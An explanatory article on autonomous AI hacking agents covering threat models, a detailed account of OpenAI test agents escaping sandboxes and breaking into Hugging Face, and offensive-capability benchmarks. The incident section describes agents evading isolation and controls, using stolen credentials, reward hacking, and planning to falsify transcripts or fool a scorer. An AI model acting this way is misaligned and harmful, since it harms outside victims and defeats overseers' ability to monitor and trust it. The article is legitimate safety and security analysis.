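# Autonomous AI hacking agents: machine speed, machine scale and whether they could attack for their own reasons

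## Who directs a cyberattack when an AI agent carries it out

A cyberattack is an attempt to enter, damage or disable a computer system without its owner's permission. Until recently, people did this by hand or wrote programs that followed a fixed series of steps. Software built on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now do much of the work. It can examine a target, try a way in, read the result and try something else. A *hacking agent* is software of this sort that gains access to computer systems without permission, whether or not anyone told it to. The last part of the definition is needed because in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to.

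So the question of who was behind an attack now has more possible answers. Telling them apart takes some background on how intrusions work and what an agent is.

### How an intrusion goes

*Common cyber attacks* (2016), a white paper from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), divides most attacks into four stages. In the survey stage, the attacker collects information about the target and looks for a vulnerability. A vulnerability is a software flaw that gives an attacker an opening, but the NCSC also uses the word for legitimate features that attackers misuse and for human error, such as choosing an easily guessed password. In the delivery stage, the attacker gets into a position to use the vulnerability, perhaps by reaching an online service or emailing someone a malicious attachment. The breach stage requires an exploit, a working way of using the vulnerability to gain access.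 If the software's maker doesn't know about the flaw when someone first uses it, the flaw is called a zero-day. In 2016, zero-days sold for hundreds of thousands of pounds.

The last stage in the white paper is "affect". Access alone is seldom the intruder's goal, and the first machine reached may hold nothing of interest. The intruder therefore explores, takes over accounts with more privileges and moves from one compromised machine to others in the same network (lateral movement). The intruder then carries out the attack's purpose, such as copying customer records, redirecting payments, locking files for ransom or switching systems off.

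People automated parts of this procedure, but attacks still needed skilled people because a persistent attacker repeats these stages many times, and nearly every repetition calls for a judgment. The attacker has to decide, for example, whether a server is worth more time, or whether an error message means that the route is blocked or only that the last attempt had a typo in it.

### What turns a language model into an agent

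A language model takes in text and produces text. If someone asks it why a website is slow, it lists some likely causes and stops. To turn the model into an AI agent, a developer puts it inside a program that runs in a loop. The program gives the model a list of its tools, such as a web browser or a window for running commands, carries out the action specified in the model's output, and adds the result to the model's next input. This repeats until the task is done or something halts the loop. An agent asked about the slow website can open the logs, find a suspicious entry, test a fix and check whether it helped. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) likewise defines an agent as a model combined with an execution loop and tools. The agent's operator is the person or group that starts it and gives it its task.

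The loop isn't specific to hacking. Companies pay penetration testers to break into their systems, and agents do that work too.

Older security tools were also heavily automated, but according to *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of the field, they mostly ran workflows that people had laid down in advance, and people had to update the rules when conditions changed. An agent revises its actions as results come in. As a result, Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) argue in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, an agent's developer has no particular flaw to report to a software maker before release, whereas someone who writes an exploit for one flaw knows what it attacks and can give a warning. An agent has an abstract goal, a set of tools and some general instruction in technique, and Happe and colleagues liken building one to teaching a class of students. Its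 abilities can also change after its developer finishes it, because a user can swap in a newer model that makes the same program better at hacking.

### What a threat model contains

Defenders can't prepare for everything, so they write a threat model, which states who might attack, with what abilities, for what purpose and by what route. The *threat modeling* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines the practice as a form of risk assessment covering both the attack and the defense. The parts that matter most are the actor, the ability, the motive and the opportunity. The NCSC points out that an attacker with plenty of ability and motive still needs an opportunity. Opportunity is the only one of the four that a defender can do much about.

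*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) gives the example of a technically skilled criminal who is short mainly of human labor. The criminal wants the largest total profit from many different victims and has no special interest in ruining any one of them. Writing out these assumptions makes it possible to change one and see how the attacker's behavior would change. If labor were no longer scarce, the same criminal with the same motive could attack companies that were previously not worth the time.

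An agent usually goes under ability in such a model, next to the attacker's other tools. But if nobody ordered the attack, the agent seems to belong under actor, and then the motive line is hard to fill in. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) met this difficulty in *Signals in the Noise* when they wrote what they believe is the first formal threat-actor profile of an AI system outside human control, because the frameworks they borrowed assume human motives and timescales. They excluded AI systems that people direct, which they treated as a serious but separate risk. They also warned, fairly, that phrases like "pursuing goals" can imply intentions that the underlying computation may not have. Saying that an agent "chose" a step need only mean that the step came from the model's output and that no person had specified it.

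Security vocabulary allows for some attacks without a motive. NIST's definition of *threat source* covers both the intentional exploitation of a vulnerability and a situation that may accidentally trigger one. An agent that breaks into a system unasked fits neither half very well. No person intended the intrusion, but the agent works through the system step by step and adjusts as it goes, which accidents don't do.

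### Four degrees of human direction

Imagine Marlowe Freight, an invented haulage company with two hundred staff, a booking website and a database of customers and prices.

**A person hacks with AI help.** A thief chooses Marlowe as a target and wants to sell its database. The thief asks a chatbot to polish an email to the accounts department and explain an error message, and does everything else by hand. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the urgent problem is this kind of attack, in which generative AI speeds up methods attackers already use, and that the fear of autonomous attacks is misplaced. That may well be right about most attacks today, but it doesn't settle much about the rarer cases where people do less.

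**A person names the target and the agent carries out the attack.** This time the thief gives an agent Marlowe's name, tells it to bring back the database, and leaves it to work alone. The agent surveys the company, gets in through the booking site, moves to the server that holds the database and copies it. A real case from July 2026, which researchers named JadePuffer, is similar. According to ITPro's *It's a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading*, a person chose the victim, set up the infrastructure and found the credentials for the first break-in, and a language model managed the rest of the ransomware attack.

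**A person gives a broad aim and the agent picks the targets.** The thief now tells the agent only to extort money from any company whose data is worth stealing. The agent checks several hundred firms and picks Marlowe because its booking site runs old software. The thief may not learn Marlowe's name until the ransom arrives. *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, an October 2025 essay on Schneier on Security, describes agents with enough freedom to turn a criminal's order to maximize profit into a whole operation. It also describes agents building attacks to a government's precise specifications, which would leave them much less to decide.

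**Nobody asked for an attack.** A law-abiding market research firm tells an agent to compile a table of freight prices in the region. Marlowe shows its prices only to customers who log in. The agent breaks in, copies the prices and completes the table. This is an *unrequested intrusion*, a break-in by an agent whose operator did not ask for one. Experiments in *The Missing Boundary* (2026) show that agents can overstep their authorized limits even when the task is legitimate and solvable. The paper concludes that developers of agents for long tasks have to preserve the prohibitions as rigorously as the objective. In the Marlowe case, the agent achieved its objective without observing the prohibition on break-ins, which the research firm may never have thought to write down.

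Some attacks fall between these cases. A thief who gives the agent a list of forty companies, or the name of an industry, has chosen part of the target and left the rest to the agent. In the last case, at Marlowe, nobody meant harm, and existing classifications tend to miss that difference. *A double-edged bleeding edge*, from the security company Sophos, arranges malicious uses of AI along a "gradient of autonomy", but even at the most autonomous end a human sets the goal. It also has a heading for "agent-initiated" compromise, but the example there is a coding agent that installs a software package someone has tampered with, so a person still meant harm.

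### Method, target and goal

The word "autonomous" runs together three choices that can come apart: how to attack, whom to attack, and what the whole effort is for.

| | Who chooses the method | Who chooses the target | Who sets the final goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person hacks with AI help | The person | The person | The person |
| A person names the target | The agent | The person | The person |
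| A person gives a broad aim | The agent | The agent | The person |
| Nobody asked for an attack | The agent | The agent | The person, who wanted something harmless |

The bottom right-hand cell is the easiest to misread. The agent was working toward the table of prices that the research firm wanted, so the break-in doesn't show that it had a purpose of its own, even though nobody asked for it to break in. The break-in was an *instrumental goal*, one pursued because it helps to reach another goal. Chocron and colleagues expect this of agents that work over long periods, which may derive intermediate goals that their operators never specified. Happe and colleagues read the OpenAI case similarly, as an agent cheating on a challenge that people had set. An agent whose final goal came from nobody would need another row in the table, and whether any real case belongs there depends partly on what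 an agent's "own reasons" means.

Mixing up the three choices leads to odd disagreements. TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds* quotes the International AI Safety Report of February 2026, which had found no reports of fully autonomous end-to-end attacks. By July, Happe and colleagues described JadePuffer as the first documented ransomware operation performed entirely by a language model. That same month, Defense One (2026) reported the security firm Check Point's findings that attackers had used AI in some form at every stage of an attack, though a company executive said this was not yet fully autonomous hacking. The disagreement comes partly from the five months that had passed and partly from differences in what people count as autonomous. JadePuffer was close to autonomous in its method but not at all in its choice of target.

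Autonomy scales measure how much supervision an AI agent has while it works, so they don't show who directs an attack. An agent can work unsupervised on a target that a person chose. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) adapts the levels used for self-driving cars into six for security work, from Level 0, with no tools, to Level 5, where the AI handles every task in all conditions without a person. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) places 39 of 47 offensive research systems at Level 3 on an autonomy scale, most of them running without human approval. Defensive systems are mostly at lower levels and keep a person involved. Many of the offensive systems ran in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep an agent away from other systems, where the researchers decide what the agent can attack.

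The consequences depend on which of these choices have passed to machines. If agents now choose the method, the pace of an attack is no longer limited by how fast a person can read, decide and type. Requiring human approval for each step won't help much against criminals because, as Happe and colleagues observe, a malicious operator can approve everything.

If agents choose the target, being small and obscure offers less protection than it did. In 2016 the NCSC distinguished between un-targeted attacks, which hit anyone with a common weakness, and targeted attacks, which are tailored to a single victim after what may be months of groundwork. An agent that finds its own victims and then studies each of them would combine the two. Blame also becomes harder to assign. Under a familiar rule that Happe and colleagues take from the law of agents and principals, whoever delegates a task is responsible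 for its foreseeable results. The thief is clearly responsible under that rule. It is less clear whether the research firm should have foreseen that a request for freight prices could lead to a break-in, although it has been harder to claim surprise since July 2026.

If agents ever set the final goal themselves, most of what now restrains attackers would have no person to target. Police arrest people, governments sanction them, and victims bargain with them over ransoms. Investigators would have to infer the agent's motive from its behavior, and there would be no operator whose arrest would stop it.

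## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's test agents

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a hacking test at OpenAI when they got out of their sandboxes and reached the internet. OpenAI found out a week after the attack ended that its agents were responsible.

Two long accounts appeared on August 26: OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, wrote the second with one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The accounts agree on most of the events but differ on what the agents were trying to achieve.

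### The test and the two models

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. Each task gives an agent a program to attack, running on a separate server, and names the one vulnerability the agent may use. The server holds a "flag", a piece of otherwise meaningless data. An agent that turns the vulnerability into a working exploit can read the flag and submit it as proof. The instructions warned agents that they would fail if they got in any other way.

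OpenAI runs ExploitGym to find the upper limit of what a model can do, so it left off the restraints that its customers' versions have, including standing instructions to stay within bounds and filters that block dangerous hacking requests. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that running the model with its products' ordinary software and instructions could cut its tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. That is reassuring about the products, but much less so about capable models run without such restraints.

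With the restraints off, safety depended on isolation. Each agent worked in its own sandbox with no direct internet connection. Agents often need packages, ready-made software that developers normally download from public sites, so OpenAI ran an internal package store to supply them. OpenAI also meant to keep the agents apart from one another, but they all used the same store, and most of the failures happened through it.

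The agents in the attack ran on two models, the public GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model of similar size. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work well with other agents, and only a few of its staff used it. METR estimates that about 95% of the agents ran on the research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI (2026) described the research model as "pre-release" in its first public statement, on July 21, and added a week later that it had never intended to release the model.

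### Notes in the package store

The events leading to the attack began in training two months earlier. On May 8, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible task, which was to complete a spreadsheet using online documents it couldn't reach. The agent kept trying, attempted to reach the internet through the package store, failed, and left a stray file behind. Four days later, another agent was missing a file it needed for its task, so it left a note in the store asking any agent that had the file to upload it. Other agents soon found notes like this and added their own, creating what OpenAI calls a "message board". The agents didn't need to hack anything to use it at first, because OpenAI had given them a shared login to the store.

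By May 26, agents had reached the internet through the store, partly by using information on the board. The same day, agents in an unrelated training exercise got online by a different path, found the publicly exposed credentials of six Hugging Face users, and used them to create a repository on the site. OpenAI has no evidence that this led to the July attack, which came more than six weeks later.

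OpenAI's staff saw some of this around May 26, when an internal team observed an agent using the board and agents going online when they weren't allowed to. The technical report records the observation but no response to it.

On June 26, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator rights over the package store, which they controlled for more than a week. On June 27 a security tool raised an alert about suspicious activity in the research network, a clearer warning than the previous one. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym agents, which were using the store to exchange messages and move through the network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the on-call staff decided the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI hasn't explained the decision. The alert may have seemed unremarkable because a hacking test naturally produces traffic that looks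 like hacking, but the test gave agents no reason to move through OpenAI's own network.

Late on July 4, the agents' traffic overloaded the store and it went down. Responders investigating the failure on July 5 found that someone had gained administrator control of the store. They took it offline, canceled the agents' credentials, blocked the route the agents had used and started a rebuilt one. OpenAI reported the flaw to the software's maker on July 6 and restarted its hacking tests on July 7.

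Accounts differ on how well OpenAI understood this episode. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026), which drew on a talk by OpenAI executives at the Black Hat security conference, said the company had discovered the agents' messages and shut the operation down. But according to the technical report, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not, at that point, know about the board or see why it mattered, although responders had identified it on June 27. So OpenAI repaired the store and sent agents back to the same test, where many of them would again have tasks they couldn't finish.

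### Back online within hours

The earliest test runs in METR's data began at about 21:00 UTC on July 7. About three hours later, agents reached a public website. By the next afternoon, they had found another way to leave each other notes in the rebuilt store.

An agent started the most important board at about 23:00 on July 8. The agent, which called itself PHASEONE10841 after its task, had concluded that the vulnerability it was supposed to use could never lead to the flag. In its first message, it asked for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

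About 1,200 agents used this board between July 8 and July 13 and left more than 70,000 messages and files on it. They were a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, but they became surprisingly well organized. They gave themselves names, assigned jobs, and developed conventions for telling others to wait while they worked on something shared. By July 13, some were signing their messages cryptographically, after one agent had accidentally posted under another's name.

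The agents soon gained much more dependable internet access. On July 9 an agent broke out of its sandbox into the machine hosting it, then got past OpenAI's controls on outgoing traffic using a zero-day in the package store's software. Agents also took over a customer's application on the cloud service Modal and used it as a base for going online and later for attacking Hugging Face. Modal said its own platform had not been breached. According to OpenAI, the agents used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the incident. They used one as a relay and another for storage, and only read data in the other two.

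Agents had brought up Hugging Face early because they thought it might host material about the test. On the morning of July 10, an agent found working credentials for Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them on the board. OpenAI counts 14 credentials, while METR counts two. For the rest of that day, much of the agents' activity consisted of trying to open accounts and asking for permission to see private datasets, which they received in a few cases.

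### Inside Hugging Face

The intrusion itself began on Saturday, July 11. At about 04:40 UTC, an agent got one of Hugging Face's servers to disclose internal files, including credentials for the production systems that run the company's service. A second agent did the same and posted about it on the board. Hundreds of agents then stopped what they were doing and joined the attack. METR found that more than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board joined, and it estimates that about 700 took part in total.

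Shortly after 16:00, an agent ran its own commands on a Hugging Face machine for the first time. The agents then took under 13 hours to get from that machine to administrator access across several clusters, which are groups of machines managed as one system.

By the end, agents had run code on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets. They had downloaded four private code repositories and some private data, including a 731-megabyte file belonging to CyberGym, a hacking test similar to ExploitGym. They had also collected credentials for the company's private network, cloud accounts and internal messaging. On July 13 they altered one private repository and proposed a code change that never went into the product. Hugging Face's first report of the attack, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), said the company had found no tampering with its public models and datasets.

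Hugging Face measured the attack by counting actions instead of agents. Its later technical timeline covers about 17,600 actions the company recovered, which the agents took from July 9 to July 13. They spent roughly two and a half days of that period inside the company's infrastructure. These actions are separate from the 70,000 items on the message board, where most of the traffic was agents talking to one another, often about other projects.

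The attack was already much weaker by the time Hugging Face shut it out. At about 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents on the board stopped running at the same moment, including the ones coordinating the intrusion. METR suspects that an outside process killed them, but it doesn't know. The remaining agents gained further access and copied more data until Hugging Face cut them off on July 13. No one knows how much further the attack would have gone if all the agents had kept running.

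### Two companies investigate the same attack

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. It said that an autonomous agent system had run the entire intrusion, and that it didn't know which model the system used. It had notified law enforcement. Its investigators had first tried to analyze the attack logs with commercial AI models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the work because the logs were full of real attack material. The investigators then switched to a model they could run on their own machines.

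On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether any of its data had been affected.

Two days later, a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert about unusual activity in the company's research systems. Over the next few hours, agents taking ExploitGym read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and gained administrator control of a cluster in OpenAI's cloud. Responders began stopping the test about five and a half hours after the alert. On July 20 they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already canceled two of them while dealing with its own break-in. Its investigation had also turned up the name of an OpenAI server. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI realized that both companies were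 investigating the same incident.

OpenAI announced on July 21 that it was responsible for the breach. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quoted the company as calling the incident "unprecedented". The statement also said that OpenAI's security team had discovered the activity internally. That is true but gives the team too much credit, because the alert on July 19 concerned an attack on OpenAI itself and came six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. The technical report mentions no alert at OpenAI while agents were inside Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reported that people familiar with the investigation had told Reuters that OpenAI noticed only after the FBI had heard about the breach. The published dates are consistent with that. Hugging Face had the name of an OpenAI server in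 its records, so OpenAI's role would probably have come out anyway, though perhaps later.

The July 19 attack remains the least documented part of the story. Some of the agents ran on a third model, from the same family as OpenAI's forthcoming Astra but with different final training. They recovered material that earlier agents had left in the package store and used it to regain administrator access. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, complains that the public knows very little about this attack and offers the hypothesis that an Astra-class model may have come across the message board for the first time.

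Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI concedes some early signals could have led to an earlier response. OpenAI also says that the monitoring it has since installed, which checks models' written reasoning as they work, would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be right, but OpenAI made it knowing what the monitor needed to catch. Better monitoring would also have helped only if someone had been willing to stop the test, and on June 27 people looked into an alert and let the test continue.

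### Tasks that no model had solved

The test itself largely explains why the agents went beyond their assigned targets and attacked an outside company. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved despite many attempts. OpenAI found that these unsolved tasks, 22% of the test, made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was more than forty times as likely to be discussed there as one that some model had solved.

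The 198 unsolved tasks aren't necessarily impossible. According to METR, ExploitGym's creators estimate that between 30% and 40% of the targets can't be exploited with the vulnerability the agent is told to use. That would be roughly 270 to 360 tasks, well above the number left unsolved. Either the estimate is too high, or models obtained the correct flags for some impossible tasks in a forbidden way and submitted them. The second explanation is quite possible, because OpenAI's version of the test checked only whether the flag was right.

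METR describes how an impossible task could lead an agent to the board. An agent that can't make the assigned vulnerability work looks for alternatives, such as another version of the target program or a published exploit. Both searches lead it to the package store, its only connection outside the sandbox, where it finds notes from other agents with the same problem. The longer an agent can keep working, the more likely it is to get that far, and OpenAI found that agents with more room to reason were more likely to use the board.

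Still, an impossible task wasn't enough by itself to lead an agent to the board. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, the fewest that "tens of thousands" could mean, and spread them evenly over the tasks, about 4,400 would have had one of the 198 unsolved tasks. Only about 1,200 agents in total used the board, so many with impossible tasks apparently never found it or ran out of time first.

OpenAI blames a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, models that persist for a long time, and messages from other agents that drew them away from their assignments. It is hard to accept that this combination was unexpected, because all three had occurred together in May, over a spreadsheet and a missing file, and OpenAI had seen agents using the board by the end of that month. Its rarity is also doubtful, since OpenAI says the scale of its training makes it difficult to ensure that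 every task can be solved as intended.

### Whether the agents wanted answers or the scorer

OpenAI has said from the start that the agents were looking for solutions. In its July 21 statement, it called them "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym" and said they had gone after test solutions in Hugging Face's production database. The August report gives the same explanation and treats the attack as *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend.

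METR's account is stranger, because in it the agents already had the answers. Within hours of the main board's founding, they had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags and could produce the right one for any task. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a short summary by the Redwood member of the team, says this took less than four hours.

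The agents held back from submitting those flags because they believed an automated scorer would check the transcript, the record of everything an agent had done, and fail any agent that had obtained its flag improperly. They had concluded this from the paper describing ExploitGym, which, as Willison notes, had been public since May 11. But OpenAI had no such check in place, so an agent could have cheated without attacking Hugging Face, by submitting its flag on July 9, and received full marks.

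Because the agents believed in the strict scorer, they tried to make their cheating look like honest work. Some tried to replace their targets with easier ones, while others looked for ways to interfere with the scorer or falsify their transcripts. One agent with an unusually large budget did much of the organizing and gave out about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Agents with little time left volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, so the others could learn from the results. According to METR, the attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. The agents hoped to find records from other ExploitGym runs, or anything else that would show how the scorer operated.

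To test this, the investigators looked at the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour for new arrivals, on the morning of July 11. Of these agents, 97 expressed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records. The investigators also had an AI model classify each agent's main motive. It labeled about 60% as mainly trying to learn about the scorer and about 30% as mainly trying to find solutions or records.

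METR's account is probably the better one, because it explains why agents that could already generate correct flags kept searching, and OpenAI's doesn't. But the percentages are less reliable than they look, because the investigators had no time to check the model's classifications carefully and say the two motives were often hard to tell apart. An agent reading another agent's successful run might have wanted the solution, a hint about the scorer, or whatever it could find. Many agents had no clear idea of how Hugging Face would help them.

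If the agents had mainly been trying to get answers, storing them somewhere safer might have removed the reason to attack. But an agent trying to understand the scorer would have had a reason to break in even if Hugging Face had held no answers.

The two accounts also give different impressions of whether the agents succeeded. OpenAI's report says that they "successfully completed" their objectives. They did get into Hugging Face, but METR found no sign that they had discovered a general way past the scorer by July 13. METR thinks interest in the attack faded partly because of the lack of useful results.

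Fortune (2026) reported in late July that the AI hadn't known it was hacking and was just completing a task. It quoted Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped write the company's post-mortem, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". METR's findings are compatible with Carreira's remark but not with the claim that the agents didn't know they were hacking, since some of them wrote in their reasoning that they didn't have permission to attack Hugging Face.

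### How much the outside investigators could check

The three-person team from METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and the contents of the main message board. They couldn't run the research model themselves or search OpenAI's systems directly, but OpenAI gave them more data when they asked.

OpenAI chose the period to investigate, June 26 to July 13, and agreed with the team on seven questions to answer. Nearly everything the team read dated from July 7 or later. The investigation did not cover how the behavior had arisen in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how well the company had investigated itself, or the July 19 attack. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, and it allowed at most thirty word-for-word extracts from the agents' reasoning. METR says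 none of the removed information was important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The investigators also admit that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting in outsiders affected some of their judgment calls in drafting and editing.

The agent counts are fairly reliable. The team picked 100 board messages at random, tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it, and concluded that the agents in its data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Its conclusions about the agents' reasoning and motives are weaker, because three people couldn't read that much text and had to leave most of it to GPT-5.6 Sol. The model missed a large amount of data when preparing one chart and reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. It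 also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, and in one case it made a plainly deceptive act sound harmless.

GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models that had carried out the attack. METR didn't catch it lying about the transcripts but says it can't rule this out. At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, also contained entries that agents had deliberately falsified. All the falsified entries the team found were small and obvious tests, apparently meant to fool the scorer rather than people, but a more skillful forgery would have been harder to spot.

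The team didn't see OpenAI's technical report before it came out and had no mandate to verify it. The public record of the warnings in May and June, and of the attack on OpenAI's own systems on July 19, therefore comes almost entirely from what OpenAI has chosen to publish.

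## How well AI agents hack without a person steering them

The attack on Hugging Face involved hundreds of agents that shared what they found, so it is a poor guide to what one agent can do alone. Researchers test this by giving an agent a target and a goal, leaving it to work, and checking whether it succeeded.

Machines were hacking on their own before large language models existed. In August 2016 DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge in Las Vegas. Each of the seven teams had built a computer system that had to find flaws in unfamiliar programs, repair its own copies and attack its opponents' copies without human help. The winning system, Mayhem, earned its makers $2 million. It then competed against teams of human hackers at the DEF CON conference and came last.

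Mayhem's task was also easier than a real intruder's. DARPA had commissioned the programs for the contest, and they ran on an operating system much simpler than any a company would use. Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) note in *ExploitGym* that other early attempts to automate exploit writing often relied on strong assumptions, for instance that the flaw would be of a certain kind or that some of the target's defenses would be off.

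### Single tasks with a known flaw

The simplest test is a "capture the flag" puzzle. The tester builds a small system with a known flaw, and the agent has to retrieve a flag like those in ExploitGym. Each puzzle tests a narrow skill, such as breaking into a website or working out what a program does without seeing its source code.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reports that no model could complete its expert-level hacking puzzles before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview, from the AI company Anthropic, solved them 73% of the time. AISI allowed each attempt up to 50 million tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes, and averaged the results over five attempts.

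The security firm Irregular has 22 short challenges covering network attacks, finding and exploiting flaws, and evading defenses. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the OpenAI model solved 20 of them at least once. It succeeded on every attempt at the first two kinds of challenge, so the two it never solved must both have been about evasion, where it averaged 52%. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model used in the July attack, had scored 51% on evasion, so GPT-6 Astra hardly improved there, although it was better at nearly everything else Irregular measured.

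Puzzles are becoming less useful for measuring how well models hack, because a perfect score can't show how good a model is. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that GPT-6 Astra has a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public test.

### Turning a flaw into a working attack

Someone who finds a flaw in a program may have only an input that makes it misbehave. Turning that input into a working attack, called an exploit, is hard even for experts. ExploitGym, the test that OpenAI's agents were taking in July, measures how well AI agents can do this. Academic researchers designed it, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave them advice and access to models.

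The agent receives a program's source code, a description of a flaw and an input that triggers it. It must then produce an exploit that runs code on the target without permission. All 898 tasks use flaws from real software. Of these tasks, 520 involve ordinary programs, 185 the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and 193 the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system.

To pass, an agent must capture the flag, and a second AI agent must confirm that the exploit used the assigned flaw. This second agent is the strict scorer that the July agents cited as a concern.

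Wang and colleagues tested seven models, with two hours per task and the targets' standard defenses switched off. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks (17%), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 120 (13%) and the older GPT-5.4 on 54. None of the other four succeeded on more than 15. GPT-5.5 cost about $35 per task on average, and its successful attempts took about 50 minutes each.

The scores probably understate what the best models could do. Some of the tasks are impossible. The time limit also mattered. When the researchers gave Mythos Preview six hours, it kept finding new exploits well after the second hour, whereas the weaker Claude Opus 4.6 had almost stopped making progress after 30 minutes. The strict scorer also rejected many successful break-ins. Mythos Preview captured 226 flags, 69 of them through a flaw other than the assigned one, and GPT-5.5 captured 210, including 90 through other flaws.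 In a few cases an agent abandoned the assigned flaw as useless and looked for another way in. The strict score is the right measure of how dangerous a particular flaw is, but I'd use the flag count to judge whether an agent can get in, since an intruder can use any flaw that works.

The researchers first ran the tests with standard defenses switched off, which made the tasks easier. They then reran the successful attempts with those defenses on, such as shuffling where a program keeps things in memory. Mythos Preview still succeeded on 45 of its 157 tasks and GPT-5.5 on 21 of its 120. Ordinary defenses therefore stopped most of the exploits, though an attacker with many targets can tolerate many failures.

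Newer models do much better. On November 5, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra tuned for security work, to selected customers. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) gives its ExploitGym score as 48.5%, up from 32.1% for GPT-5.6 Cyber. OpenAI ran those tests itself and may have used a different time limit or scoring rule, so the results aren't directly comparable with the 17% for Mythos Preview. Any impossible tasks also count as failures, so GPT-6 Cyber probably solved more than 48.5% of the solvable ones.

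Unlike ExploitGym, Irregular's FrontierCyber doesn't give the agent a flaw to start from. Its 226 challenges use current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws, and the agent may have to discover a zero-day to succeed. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular had sorted the challenges by predicted difficulty, but both models did better on the "Hard" ones than on the "Medium" ones, so the labels are a poor guide to actual difficulty, except for the top category, "Elite", where neither model solved anything. GPT-6 Astra found several zero-days, including one in a widely used database system, and Irregular is reporting them to the companies and projects concerned.

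### Crossing a whole network

An intruder who reaches one machine usually still has many steps left. Ghanem (2025) explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that AISI had moved beyond puzzles because they were too simple and unrealistic and represented defensive monitoring poorly. AISI started building "cyber ranges", simulated networks that an agent has to work through by itself.

The first well-known cyber range, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a small company network in which AISI planted a weak route. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a later version of the same model completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt and thought a larger budget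 would probably have raised the scores.

*The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the US defense contractor Booz Allen, compares 18 American and Chinese models on one network. Each model controlled an attacking machine, issuing commands one at a time with no extra software to help it, and tried to gain administrator control of the network. In the easier version the model started with a stolen employee login, and in the harder one it started outside the network with nothing. Booz Allen scored the attempts from the network's logs and sensors, which is sensible because models sometimes report successes they haven't had.

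Claude Mythos gained administrator control in every attempt with the login, and was the only model to also do so without one. Three others, Grok-4.5, Muse Spark 1.1 and GLM-5.2, gained administrator control too, evidently only with the login. All but one of the 18 models at least got into the network. Booz Allen separately tested whether the models could find flaws in compiled software. Models from both countries scored close to the maximum on a flaw that the testers had planted, but only Mythos 5 understood a real, previously unseen flaw well enough to exploit it. High scores on planted flaws may therefore be a bad guide to performance on real ones.

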